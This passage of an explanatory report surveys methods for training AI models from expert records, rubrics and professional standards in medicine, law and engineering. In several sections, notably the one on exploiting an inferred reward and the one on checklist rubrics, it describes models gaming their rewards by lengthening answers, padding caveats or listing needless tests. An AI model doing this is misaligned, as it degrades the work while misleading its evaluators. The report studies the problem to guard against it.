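| Surgeons | 70% | 29% | 1% | | |
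| Compromise 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Compromise 2 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Imitation's gap is the average of log(expert's probability / model's probability) over the surgeons' answers. Imitation leads to the first compromise, which gives one patient in five a muddled plan. The critic's gap is the average of log(model's probability / expert's probability) over the model's answers. The critic leads to the second compromise, which almost never recommends physiotherapy.

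The second compromise is better if the 70% follow a professional norm. If they follow a local error, this compromise discards the minority's correct choices, much as low-temperature sampling does.

Sun and van der Schaar's experiments are consistent with this. One task was to respond harmlessly to provocative questions, which allows few kinds of answer, and imitation did at least as well as GPT-4, which had written the demonstrations. Imitation did worse than GPT-4 on a task that called for helpful answers, which can vary much more.

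### From a single critic to self-play

The idea is older than today's language models. Cai and colleagues trace inverse reinforcement learning to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, and training a model against a critic to Ho and Ermon in 2016. Sun and van der Schaar applied a simplified form of the idea to aligning language models in 2024.

A critic may learn to recognise the author instead of the quality of the answer. If physicians write "SOB" where the model writes "shortness of breath", the critic can tell the two apart perfectly without learning any medicine. One remedy has been to train the critic on answers from two versions of the same model, using those from after imitation training as good examples and those from before it as bad ones. The two versions write in similar ways, so the critic has to rely on what imitation training changed.

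Sun and van der Schaar then skipped the repeated cycle and used the critic only to pick the best of several answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred these picks to the imitation model's ordinary answers in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. The critic's picks beat those of a reward model fitted to human comparisons 42% to 23% on harmlessness but lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with ties in the rest.

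That is a good result for a reward that needed no human comparisons, although the models were small and GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations. But the remedy has a drawback when the records vary in quality, because the critic rewards every change that imitation made to the model, including bad habits copied from the records.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, removed the separate critic. Their method, DITTO, starts with a little imitation training. The model then writes its own answers to the same tasks, and DITTO treats every expert text as better than every text by the model, and the model's later texts as better than its earlier ones. In each batch of comparisons, 70% pair an expert text with one from the current model, 20% pair an expert text with one from an earlier version, and 10% pair texts from two versions of the model.

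With fewer than ten demonstrations per author, DITTO's win rates on emails, blog posts and news articles averaged 11 percentage points higher than imitation's. A lawyer who wants drafts in their own style could try DITTO with a handful of their letters. But these experiments measured how well the model matched a person's style and task. DITTO's assumption also fails wherever the model already writes a better answer than the expert.

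A related method called self-play, or SPIN, works with thousands of demonstrations. In each round, the model learns to prefer the expert's text to the text it wrote in the previous round. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, compared SPIN with their own method, which keeps a separate reward model and retrains it in every round. Both started from a model that scored 5.37 on a test of general conversation.

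| Method | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Separate reward model | 6.33 | 6.60 |

Self-play collapsed in a rival team's run, so better settings might avoid the problem. The separate reward model's results are more worrying for professional use. On a public test of reward models, it chose the better of two answers 88% of the time in reasoning but only 49% of the time in safety, no better than chance. The model it started from had scored 62% in safety. The demonstrations were general conversations, which probably included few cases where safety was at stake. A hospital could get a similar result if its archive consists mostly of routine visits.

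### Comparing the expert's answer with the model's

Cai and colleagues designed their method, RARO, for tasks where experts' answers are plentiful but their reasoning is missing. Most orders and drawings are records of this kind. Imitation works badly on them if the model reasons before it answers. Developers would have to calculate the probability of the expert's answer by adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impossible in practice. RARO's critic judges only the final answer, so the model can find its own reasoning.

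One language model plays both parts. It first reasons about a task and writes an answer. Then, as the critic, it reads that answer next to the expert's and either says which one is the expert's or declares a tie. In a check on mathematics problems, these rewards worked best:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
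| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Wrongly picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the critic does better by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. Without ties, it would have to guess once the model wrote as well as the expert, and equally good answers would earn 1 or 0 at random instead of the steady 0.6 they get from a tie.

The model also learns tricks that the critic fails to detect. When the critic learns to detect one trick, the model switches to another, and it can return to the first once the critic no longer detects it. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's training pairs from earlier in the run. Without those older pairs, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with imitation (35.7%).

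| Task | Model size (parameters) | Imitation | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine four numbers to make 24 | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath: general mathematics problems | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry: share of wins against the expert's poem | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |

These are large gains, and on Countdown RARO came close to a method that could check every answer. But Cai and colleagues deliberately started from models that didn't reason, and their imitation training taught only the answers. Much of RARO's advantage probably comes from getting the model to reason at all. Leading models already reason, and Cai and colleagues leave the question of whether RARO improves a model that reasons well to future work.

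The poetry task is the closest to professional writing, because neither a poem nor a letter of advice has a single correct answer. GPT-5 judged the poems. Training was unstable, and the rewards fluctuated even as quality improved overall. The critic explains its verdicts in words, but it may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so an auditor would struggle to turn its explanations into a stable list of what the model had learned to do.

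### Sorting answers by the expert's conclusion

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found another way to stop a critic from simply recognising the author. Their method, R-AIRL, puts text by the expert and text by the model in both groups:

| Group | Text by the expert | Text by the model |
|---|---|---|
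| Good examples | The original reasoning | Reasoning that reaches the expert's answer |
| Bad examples | A copy with errors added | Reasoning that reaches a different answer |

An expert might multiply 5 mg per kilogram by 20 kilograms to get a dose of 100 mg, while a corrupted copy of the reasoning might add the numbers to get 25 mg. The two read alike, so the critic has to check the arithmetic to tell them apart. Fanconi and colleagues corrupted mathematics answers by changing signs and numbers. For the other subjects, they had a ChatGPT model write plausible reasoning for the wrong options.

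Sorting by the expert's answer improved results the most. In a test of a small model on school mathematics, accuracy was 31% when the critic compared expert text with model text in the usual way, and 56% when it used the sorted groups. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the researchers added the corrupted copies.

The critic can score the reasoning once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. Scoring once at the end was the most reliable, and the table compares that version with imitation.

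| Model | School mathematics | Academic questions in many subjects | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% → 85.8% | 48.1% → 48.5% | 65.4% → 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 66.6% → 80.6% | 47.2% → 43.3% | 79.5% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% → 90.4% | 53.9% → 55.6% | 67.4% → 68.9% |

R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of the nine settings, but only the gains in mathematics are clearly larger than the margins of error. The two medical gains are 1.7 and 1.5 percentage points, and each of the figures being compared has a margin of error of more than 2 points. A language model wrote the medical demonstrations and doctors checked their quality, so the experiment shows little about learning from physicians' own records.

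The sorting step also requires a single correct answer for each case, which most archives lack. In an exam, the expert's answer is the correct one, so checking whether the model agrees with the expert is almost the same as checking it against the answer key. In a hospital's records, the expert's answer may be a defensive scan, and R-AIRL would then put sound reasoning against the scan among the bad examples. A contract has no single conclusion to compare. The method suits records that end in a definite decision, such as a diagnosis, after an audit has confirmed that the decisions were right.

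Scoring every token worked poorly for training. In one case it led to 38.4% accuracy, compared with 85.8% when scoring at the end. But it may help reviewers find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into otherwise correct arithmetic and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. With the best critic, the fall came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. They tested this only on arithmetic, and a misread guideline or a missing contract term may not cause such a sharp fall.

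### A reward that people can read

The critics in RARO and R-AIRL are language models with billions of parameters, so nobody can list what they reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) replaces the critic with a short formula. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer's length, and the share of its text on each of five topics. Another language model supplies the two scores.

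The critic computes D = sigmoid(b + weighted sum), where the sum covers the eight features, their squares and the product of every pair. It has 8 + 8 + 28 = 44 weights and one constant, b. The reward is log D. As the model changes, PARED keeps the eight features but refits the weights to the model's recent answers.

Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write demonstrations for two audiences, adults and children. They fitted a separate critic for each audience and used both to train one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

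| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED added 6.8 percentage points when used after imitation, which is more than the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions, but it did worse than imitation when used alone. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than imitation both alone and after an imitation stage, though the margins of error overlap slightly. This makes PARED worth considering for a small practice whose audit leaves only a few hundred good records.

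Learning how much of each feature the demonstrations contain also seems to matter. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the imitation model only to raise its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, it won 73.8% of comparisons, fewer than with PARED. But on a different model, Gemma 3-4B, raising the scores directly won 75.9% and PARED won 61.8%, so the advantage depends on the model. Language models also wrote the demonstrations, scored the features and judged the results, so human experts might rank the methods differently.

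### How a model exploits an inferred reward

A model can raise an inferred reward without improving its work. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by fitting PARED's critic once, after imitation, and then leaving it unchanged. The critic's weights on length were positive for both audiences, so it scored longer answers as more expert. During training, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the critic scored an expert's demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time.

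The longer answers were worse. The trained model won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original model, down from 79.0% after imitation alone. When the researchers refitted the critic during training, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the model won 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well; the model won 83.7% with a fixed critic and 84.6% with a refitted one.

The same thing could happen with caveats in legal advice. Suppose a law firm's letters contain four caveats on average and the model's contain two. A critic whose only input is the number of caveats, n, might learn D = sigmoid(n − 3).

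| Caveats in the letter | Critic's probability that a lawyer wrote it | Reward log D | Reward log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | −1.31 | −1 |
| 4 | 73% | −0.31 | 1 |
| 8 | 99% | −0.01 | 5 |

At first, the model adds useful caveats, such as a warning that the advice depends on a document the client hasn't sent. Once it runs out of those, it adds that the law may change and that other lawyers may disagree. The first kind of reward increases very little with each caveat after the fourth but never decreases, while the second increases as much for the eighth caveat as for the third. The client has to search a longer letter for the answer.

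Refitting the critic helps here too. If the model now writes eight caveats per letter and the lawyers still write four, the new critic penalises long lists because they distinguish the model's letters from the lawyers', and further training reduces the number of caveats. A critic with a squared term, like PARED's, can learn that about four is typical and penalise letters with more or fewer.

The model can still put the right number of caveats in the wrong letters. Suppose simple and difficult matters are equally common, and the lawyers write one caveat in simple matters and seven in difficult ones. A model that always writes four has the right average, but the critic can detect the difference because the average square is 25 for the lawyers and 16 for the model. A model that writes one or seven at random matches the lawyers on both measures. To detect that, the critic needs a feature that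 connects the letter to the case, such as the number of caveats that match an actual gap in the client's file.

### What this means for medicine, law and engineering

None of these experiments used clinical notes, contracts or engineering drawings. Language models wrote most of the demonstrations, though people wrote some, including the school mathematics solutions and DITTO's emails. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) proposes deriving rewards for treatment decisions from documents such as discharge summaries, an approach it calls "largely unexplored" in clinical reinforcement learning. An organisation that tries any of these methods on its own archive should treat the attempt as an experiment.

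A better critic wouldn't solve the problem of defensive practice, because the critic learns how experts' answers differ from the model's, and a defensive scan identifies an answer as a physician's as reliably as a necessary scan does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies directly to inferred rewards, since behaviour alone doesn't reveal what the expert valued. If two of the lawyers' four caveats serve only to protect the firm, a model that learns the reward perfectly will write those two as well. Developers should therefore show the critic only records that the audit supports.

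Missing information can do more damage here than in imitation. If radiologists mention earlier X-rays that the model can't see, the critic will learn to treat such remarks as a sign of an expert's report, and the reward will push the model to invent them.

In law, a critic trained on briefs will reward one-sided argument, even in a memo that should warn the client about weaknesses. Contracts and briefs are also long, and RARO's training was least stable on its longer, more creative task.

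Engineering has an advantage because software can check some of the work. Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, a method by Damani and colleagues in which the critic's score counts only for answers that pass an automatic check. A software team could run its tests first, then use a critic to judge whether the code is written the way the team writes it. But the check needs to cover more than safety, because an oversized beam passes every strength calculation, and a critic that has learned from a firm's oversized beams will reward it.

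A readable reward at least lets someone look for such problems. A partner who finds a large positive weight on caveats can remove the feature if nobody can justify it. But if letters with more caveats are also longer, the critic may put the weight on length, and the habit will persist without a large weight on caveats to reveal it. Products of features also make the weights harder to interpret, because a weight that looks harmless alone may matter a lot in long letters. PARED also doesn't measure anything outside its list of features, so a model can get worse at citing the right statute without any change in its reward.

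### When plain imitation is the better choice

Imitation is enough when a task has few acceptable answers, as with a standard referral letter or a routine permit form. It also lets developers leave a single faulty passage out of the training target. RARO and PARED score whole answers, so one bad paragraph affects the reward for the rest of the answer.

An organisation without a reliable way to check answers should also stay with imitation. Fanconi and colleagues saw the inferred reward rise in some runs while accuracy didn't. They used correct answers to choose which version of each model to keep, and Cai and colleagues kept the version that did best on a validation set. A hospital or firm would need a similar set of checked cases, separate from those it keeps for the final evaluation. It would also need more computing power, because the model writes many answers per task and the critic trains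 alongside it.

An inferred reward is worth trying after imitation has produced most of the improvement, particularly if good demonstrations are scarce or show decisions without reasons. Developers can first use the critic only to choose among several answers, which leaves the model unchanged. In R-AIRL's tests on medical exam questions, choosing the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by 0.1 to 5.8 percentage points over a random choice. PARED's choice from 16 answers beat another answer from the same set in 58% of comparisons. An organisation can run the same test with its own experts on about a hundred cases. If they don't prefer the critic's choice to a random one, there is little reason to train on its reward.

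## Using written professional standards alongside the records

Imitation and inferred rewards both teach a model what experts did. Professions also write down what their members ought to do, in clinical guidelines, statutes, codes of conduct and engineering codes. For example, a guideline lists the symptoms that justify a head scan, while a thousand orders for head scans don't show which patients needed them.

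A profession has already debated its written standards, so they are a good source for the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows are necessary. They also carry more weight than common practice, which counts only as evidence of reasonable care under the newer American malpractice standard.

Developers have to convert most standards into another form before training on them. They can turn a standard, or an expert's reference answer, into a rubric for scoring the model's answers, or use it to generate comparisons.

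### Turning reference answers into rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a second model acts as judge and checks the trained model's answers against the rubric. In the simplest version,

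reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the right patient data but recommends the dangerous dose of all 780 units at once still meets one essential and one important criterion, so it gets 1.7/5.3, or 32%, of the reward.

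In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, then tested the model on another 1,000.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
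| Judge's score, comparing with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Expert answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as text to imitate, which is encouraging for an organisation with a few thousand good answers. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it favours a model trained with rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, rubrics improved on the judge's unaided score by only about 7% in relative terms. Rubrics may also be poor at distinguishing between two good answers, as they were when lawyers used them in *JudgmentBench*.

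### Generating comparisons from explicit criteria

If an expert prefers an answer that is longer, clearer and better sourced, the comparison doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, avoid this by starting from the criterion. Their method, CAPS, has five steps:

1. A language model reads one criterion, such as an article of a statute, and writes cases in which it should matter.
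2. Several models write a total of 20 answers to each case.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 1 to 10 for how well it meets the criterion. In a separate request that leaves out the criterion, the judge scores the answer's general quality.
4. The method drops a case unless the answers that meet the criterion also have higher general quality, by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations on average.
5. It pairs answers that meet the criterion with answers that don't, and keeps pairs that differ mainly on the criterion.

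For step 5, CAPS divides the gap between the two answers' criterion scores by the larger of that gap and the gap in their general quality scores, and keeps the pair only if the result is at least 0.6. In one legal case, a painter borrows 200,000 yuan in the name of an unregistered studio, which has only 10,000 left when the loan is due. Both answers correctly conclude that the painter must pay. The better one relies on Article 104 of China's Civil Code, which makes the founder of such an organisation liable for its debts. The other applies a rule about shareholders who abuse limited liability, although the studio isn't a company. The criterion scores are 9 and 5 and the quality scores are 9 and 7, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1. CAPS would discard a pair with a criterion gap of 2 and a quality gap of 5, because the ratio would be 0.4.

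Training then makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B first, then Qwen3-14B.

| Training | Medicine (HealthBench) | Legal practice (PLawBench) | Legal reasoning (MSLR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 / 45.3 | 41.3 / 46.3 | 55.6 / 60.4 |
| 35,000 general comparisons by people | 45.2 / 47.6 | 44.9 / 49.4 | 45.0 / 47.7 |
| Imitation of medical or legal answers | 41.8 / 44.1 | 26.4 / 40.0 | 31.4 / 46.3 |
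| CAPS | 45.3 / 47.9 | 47.9 / 51.3 | 61.6 / 65.8 |

The legal gains of 4.9 to 6.6 points are the stronger result, because the other training data lowered the scores on legal reasoning. In medicine, CAPS only matched the general comparisons, though it used about 2,000 pairs instead of 35,000. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the medical differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points are too small to interpret.

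Judging answers against the statute seems to matter more than the filters in steps 4 and 5. When Wang, Lu and colleagues removed both filters, the smaller model's score on legal practice fell only from 47.9 to 46.2. When they chose pairs at random, it fell to 33.4, below the untrained model's score, probably because many random pairs had the answer with the wrong law labelled as the better one.

The medical data cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, most of it for 5.4 million calls to the judge. That is less than $1 per pair, compared with about $10 for a lawyer's comparison at the lower rate of pay. The low price depends on trusting the judge. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the cases and gave both scores, so if it misreads a statute, the error can pass every check.

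The legal experiments cover only Chinese law, and the criteria come from six statutes. In countries such as England and the United States, judges make much of the law through their decisions, and nobody has shown that CAPS works with criteria drawn from those decisions. The cases are also invented. An organisation could use real cases from its archive in step 1, but this is also untested.

### Splitting legal answers into checkable points

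Both methods rely on a judge to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, but a long legal answer can contain both correct and incorrect statements. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work and built a tool that follows the same steps. The tool splits an answer into single statements, labels each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds any important points that are missing.

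Suppose a client asks about the payment terms in a contract. The answer makes two correct and relevant statements and one irrelevant one, and omits that the supplier may suspend its services if payment is late. LeMAJ calculates

- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2/2 = 100%
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2/3 = 67%
- recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2/3 = 67%

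The relevance score, known as F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), again 67%.

Two legal experts reviewed 150 answers about contracts, both in the ordinary way and using LeMAJ's statements. With the statements, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but on relevance it rose only from 53% to 54%. The rise in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers were correct and the experts would often agree by chance. If each approved 90% of answers at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The two reviews also used different scoring scales, which may explain some of the change.

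LeMAJ's automatic scores for correctness correlated at 0.70 with experts' scores on public contracts, but at only 0.26 on contracts from Robin AI, the legal AI company that helped develop LeMAJ. An organisation should therefore test an automatic judge like this on its own documents before using it to train a model.

### Checking designs against engineering codes

In software and mathematics, a computer can check an answer and turn the result into a reward. *Engineering as Code* (2026) argues that engineering design has lacked this kind of reward because designs rarely exist in a form that a computer can check. Structural engineering comes closest to allowing such checks, since many of its rules are numerical limits.

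In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), Luo, Lin and colleagues had a language model design beams, trusses and frames. Software calculated how each structure would behave under load and compared the results with limits based on Chinese codes. For example, a simple beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, which is 36 mm for a 9-metre beam. If the beam sags 43.6 mm, the model receives a message that the sag is 21% over the limit, with an instruction to make the beam deeper or use stronger material. It then tries again, up to ten times.

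Across 44 cases, this raised the share of compliant designs from 56.8% to 98.6%. All the remaining failures were frames that needed a different layout, and the system marked them as failed. The designs also used about 6% less material, because a further round of revision scored them on economy as well as safety. The same approach could help a firm whose records contain many oversized beams.

The 98.6% overstates how well the designs meet the code, because the checker that guided the repairs also graded the results, and it covered only some of the limits on sagging, stress and slenderness. Luo and colleagues also didn't train the model. *Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a computed reward to train a model to write programs that simulate buildings. Most of the reward depended on whether the program ran and gave the building a realistic period of vibration,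 which checks physics but not whether the building complies with a code.

Someone also has to turn each clause of a building code into a program. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, trained a model on 664 Singapore regulations paired with outlines of the programs that a real project had written for them. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation training reduced the number of parts the model invented. The reward measured how closely the model's outline matched the project's, so it didn't test whether the finished program would check a building correctly.

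*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did test that. Experts drew up a flowchart for each of ten rules and labelled the relevant parts of sample buildings. AI agents then wrote a program for each rule and revised it until its verdicts matched the labels. With the best model, the programs matched the experts' verdicts on new buildings 97.6% of the time on average and cost $4.59 per rule, not counting the experts' time.

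One rule requires parking bays to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. Even this rule leaves open how to measure a bay that a column partly blocks. The flowchart exempts bays on upper storeys and sends any bay of 10 metres or more to a person, because a bay that size is probably a mistake in the building model. A reward based on such a program should leave out the cases that need a person instead of counting them as failures.

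### Checklists that reward listing everything

In 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported in *Science* that an OpenAI model scored 89% on a set of patient-management cases, compared with 34% for physicians. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the blogger allenlimd, reproduces a letter to the journal that objects to the scoring. On one question about unexplained weight loss, answers could earn points for 22 items and lost none for unnecessary or wrong tests. In another part of the study, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. Its plan received 1 point out of 2 for being "helpful".

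The letter doesn't establish how much of the 55-point gap comes from the rubric, and the physicians' scores came from an earlier study with different graders. But a training reward with the same flaw would do more damage than a flawed test, because the model would learn to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model beat the original when AI judges used the rubric, but lost to the original when the same class of judges compared overall quality without a rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness more than it penalised wordiness and factual errors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models that pad their answers to satisfy completeness criteria.

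Penalising irrelevant items, as LeMAJ does, can reverse the ranking. Suppose a patient needs five tests. A physician orders four of them and nothing else, while a model orders all five and 25 others. The model ranks higher if only the needed tests count, but a penalty for the 25 unnecessary ones could put the physician ahead.

| | Additive rubric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 80% | 100% | 80% | 89% |
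| Model | 100% | 17% | 100% | 29% |

But someone has to decide which tests are unnecessary, and LeMAJ's reviewers agreed least about relevance. Pitfall criteria are another option, but Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without them. A model had written those pitfalls, and the researchers suggest that it takes an expert to anticipate the mistakes that matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria into dimensions and requiring an answer to meet all the criteria in a dimension together. In the bicarbonate example, an answer might then earn credit for the calculation only if it also recommended a safe dose.

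### Advice that sounds more certain than the guideline

A medical guideline usually grades each recommendation as strong or weak and rates the evidence for it. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 preserves these grades. They wrote a short case for each of 59 recommendations on bowel cancer and polyps, and three specialists reviewed the model's answers.

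The model's answers followed the guideline in 91.5% of cases, but their wording matched the strength of the recommendation and evidence in only 74.6%. For weak recommendations, the wording matched in 5 of 15 cases, typically because the model wrote "should" where the guideline left room for judgment. When the prompt asked the model to take the strength and evidence into account, the overall match rose to 94.9%. This fix is easy to try, although the prompt described exactly what the reviewers were grading and the model answered each question only once.

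Rubrics can introduce the same fault during training. The reference answer about bicarbonate called 150 units "a prudent approach", while the rubric required "a clear recommendation" of that amount. A model trained on many such criteria would learn to sound certain. Each criterion should therefore include the grade of the recommendation behind it, and if that recommendation is weak, the criterion should reward answers that present a choice. A well-worded answer that follows the guideline can still harm a patient, so agreement with a standard doesn't prove that an answer is safe.

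### When a record and a standard disagree

Standards don't cover most of the decisions in an archive, and they may give little firm guidance on the ones they do cover. Of Maida and colleagues' 59 recommendations, 25 were weak or rested on low-quality evidence. Before building rubrics, developers should count how many of their cases have a clear answer in a standard. For the rest, they still need audited records and expert judgment.

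Standards also go out of date, and good practitioners sometimes change their practice before a committee revises the guideline. Neither the record nor the standard should win automatically. Developers can handle conflicts in four steps:

1. Check the dates. Compare the record with the version in force when the expert wrote it, then with the current one.
2. Look for a documented exception, either in the standard or in the rest of the file.
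3. Send a sample of the unexplained conflicts to an independent expert. If the expert usually sides with the records, the standard may be the one that needs correcting.
4. Log the decision with the reason, the version and strength of the standard, and the name of the person who decided.

Suppose a clinic has 400 letters telling patients with three small, low-risk polyps to have another colonoscopy in three years. The current guideline recommends that these patients return to routine screening.

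| Letters | What the clinic finds | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | They predate the current guideline and followed the old one | Keep as background, but don't train the model to repeat the interval |
| 60 | They are recent and give a reason, such as a poor view of the bowel | Train on them, with the reason in the input |
| 90 | They are recent and give no reason | Send 30 to an expert |

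The expert finds that 24 of the 30 letters came from a template that nobody had updated. In the other six, the referral mentions a close relative with bowel cancer, which the expert accepts as a reason for the earlier examination. If the remaining 60 letters are similar, about 48 are errors and 12 are justified. Deleting all 60 would remove the examples from which the model can learn when to make an exception, so the clinic checks the referral behind each letter first.

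The clinic can then turn each error into a comparison by pairing the old letter with a corrected one for the same patient. If the guideline's recommendation had been weak, the expert might accept either interval, and the clinic shouldn't train the model to treat the three-year letter as wrong. When the guideline next changes, the clinic can use the log to find the letters and comparisons it has to review.

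## Testing the model on held-out and altered cases

Once a clinic has sorted its letters and trained a model on them, it needs to find out what the model learned. It can keep some records out of training and see how closely the model's answers match them. This catches a model that has learned too little, but not one that has learned the experts' mistakes.

### Agreement with held-out records

Evaluators can measure a model's agreement with an expert by the probability it assigns to the expert's text, by how often its decisions match the expert's, or by how well a critic can tell its work from the expert's.

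Suppose the model gives the physician's order "repeat potassium tomorrow" a probability of 0.12. The average log-probability over its three tokens is log(0.12)/3 = −0.71. Evaluators usually report this as *perplexity*, which is exp(0.71), or about 2.0. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing each token from two equally likely options.

Perplexity barely reflects the decisions that matter most. If two tokens in a 200-token note determine the treatment, and a fault in the model cuts the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.05, the average log-probability falls by 2 × log(10)/200 = 0.023 and perplexity rises by about 2%. The model could offset this by predicting copied text slightly better, and copied text made up half of the text in notes at the University of Pennsylvania.

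Counting matching decisions is closer to what a clinic cares about, but it can mislead. If physicians scanned 70% of patients with a certain head injury for no reason visible in the records, a model that scans 70% of them at random matches the physicians in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. A model that scans everyone matches them in 70%. A model can therefore score higher by always doing what physicians only usually do. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0 for both models.

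A critic that picks out the expert's answer only half the time has found no difference between the expert and the model. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the difference may be a serious fault or just writing style, so evaluators have to read some of the answers it identified.

All three measures give a higher score to a model that copies errors in the records. Suppose a hospital holds back 1,000 records of yes-or-no decisions, and an audit finds that 200 of them follow an outdated protocol. Model A has learned that protocol, while Model B makes the right decision every time.

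| Records | Model A matches | Model B matches |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 80% |
| The 800 sound ones | 100% | 100% |
| The 200 outdated ones | 100% | 0% |

Model A also gives the experts' text a higher probability, and a critic can recognise Model B by its departures from the protocol. The hospital can see that B is better only if it splits the held-out records by the audit's labels.

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a survey that 137 primary-care physicians had answered in 2017, about which preventive services to discuss with two patients. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the physicians'. But earlier research had found that physicians give too little priority to lifestyle advice, and the models gave it even less. In short visits, 38% of physicians said they would probably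 or definitely discuss diet, exercise and weight, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians that the models played. Several models still chose services worth more years of life per choice than the physicians did, so the correlation was a poor guide to whether the models' choices were better or worse than the physicians'.

Evaluators should hold out all of a patient's records together, and do the same with contracts from one template and copies of one code file. If they pick notes at random, copies of the same note will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well from memory. Holding out a whole hospital or firm is also useful. If the model matches physicians at the hospital it was trained on much better than those at another hospital, it may have learned local habits, although the patients may also differ.

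### Changing one detail

An altered-case test compares a model's answers to two slightly different versions of a case, so it doesn't need correct records. Whether the answer should change depends on what was altered.

| Change to the case | What the answer should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's brother is a malpractice lawyer | Stay the same | Defensive practice |
| A different insurer covers the patient | Recommend the same care, though perhaps a cheaper version of the drug | A billing habit |
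| The note has another hospital's name and layout | Stay the same, if both hospitals have the same equipment | A local habit |
| The patient describes the same symptoms more anxiously | Stay the same | Sensitivity to wording |
| The patient asks for the scan a third time | Stay the same | Yielding to pressure |
| The patient's kidneys work poorly | Change the dose or the drug | Repeating the usual order |
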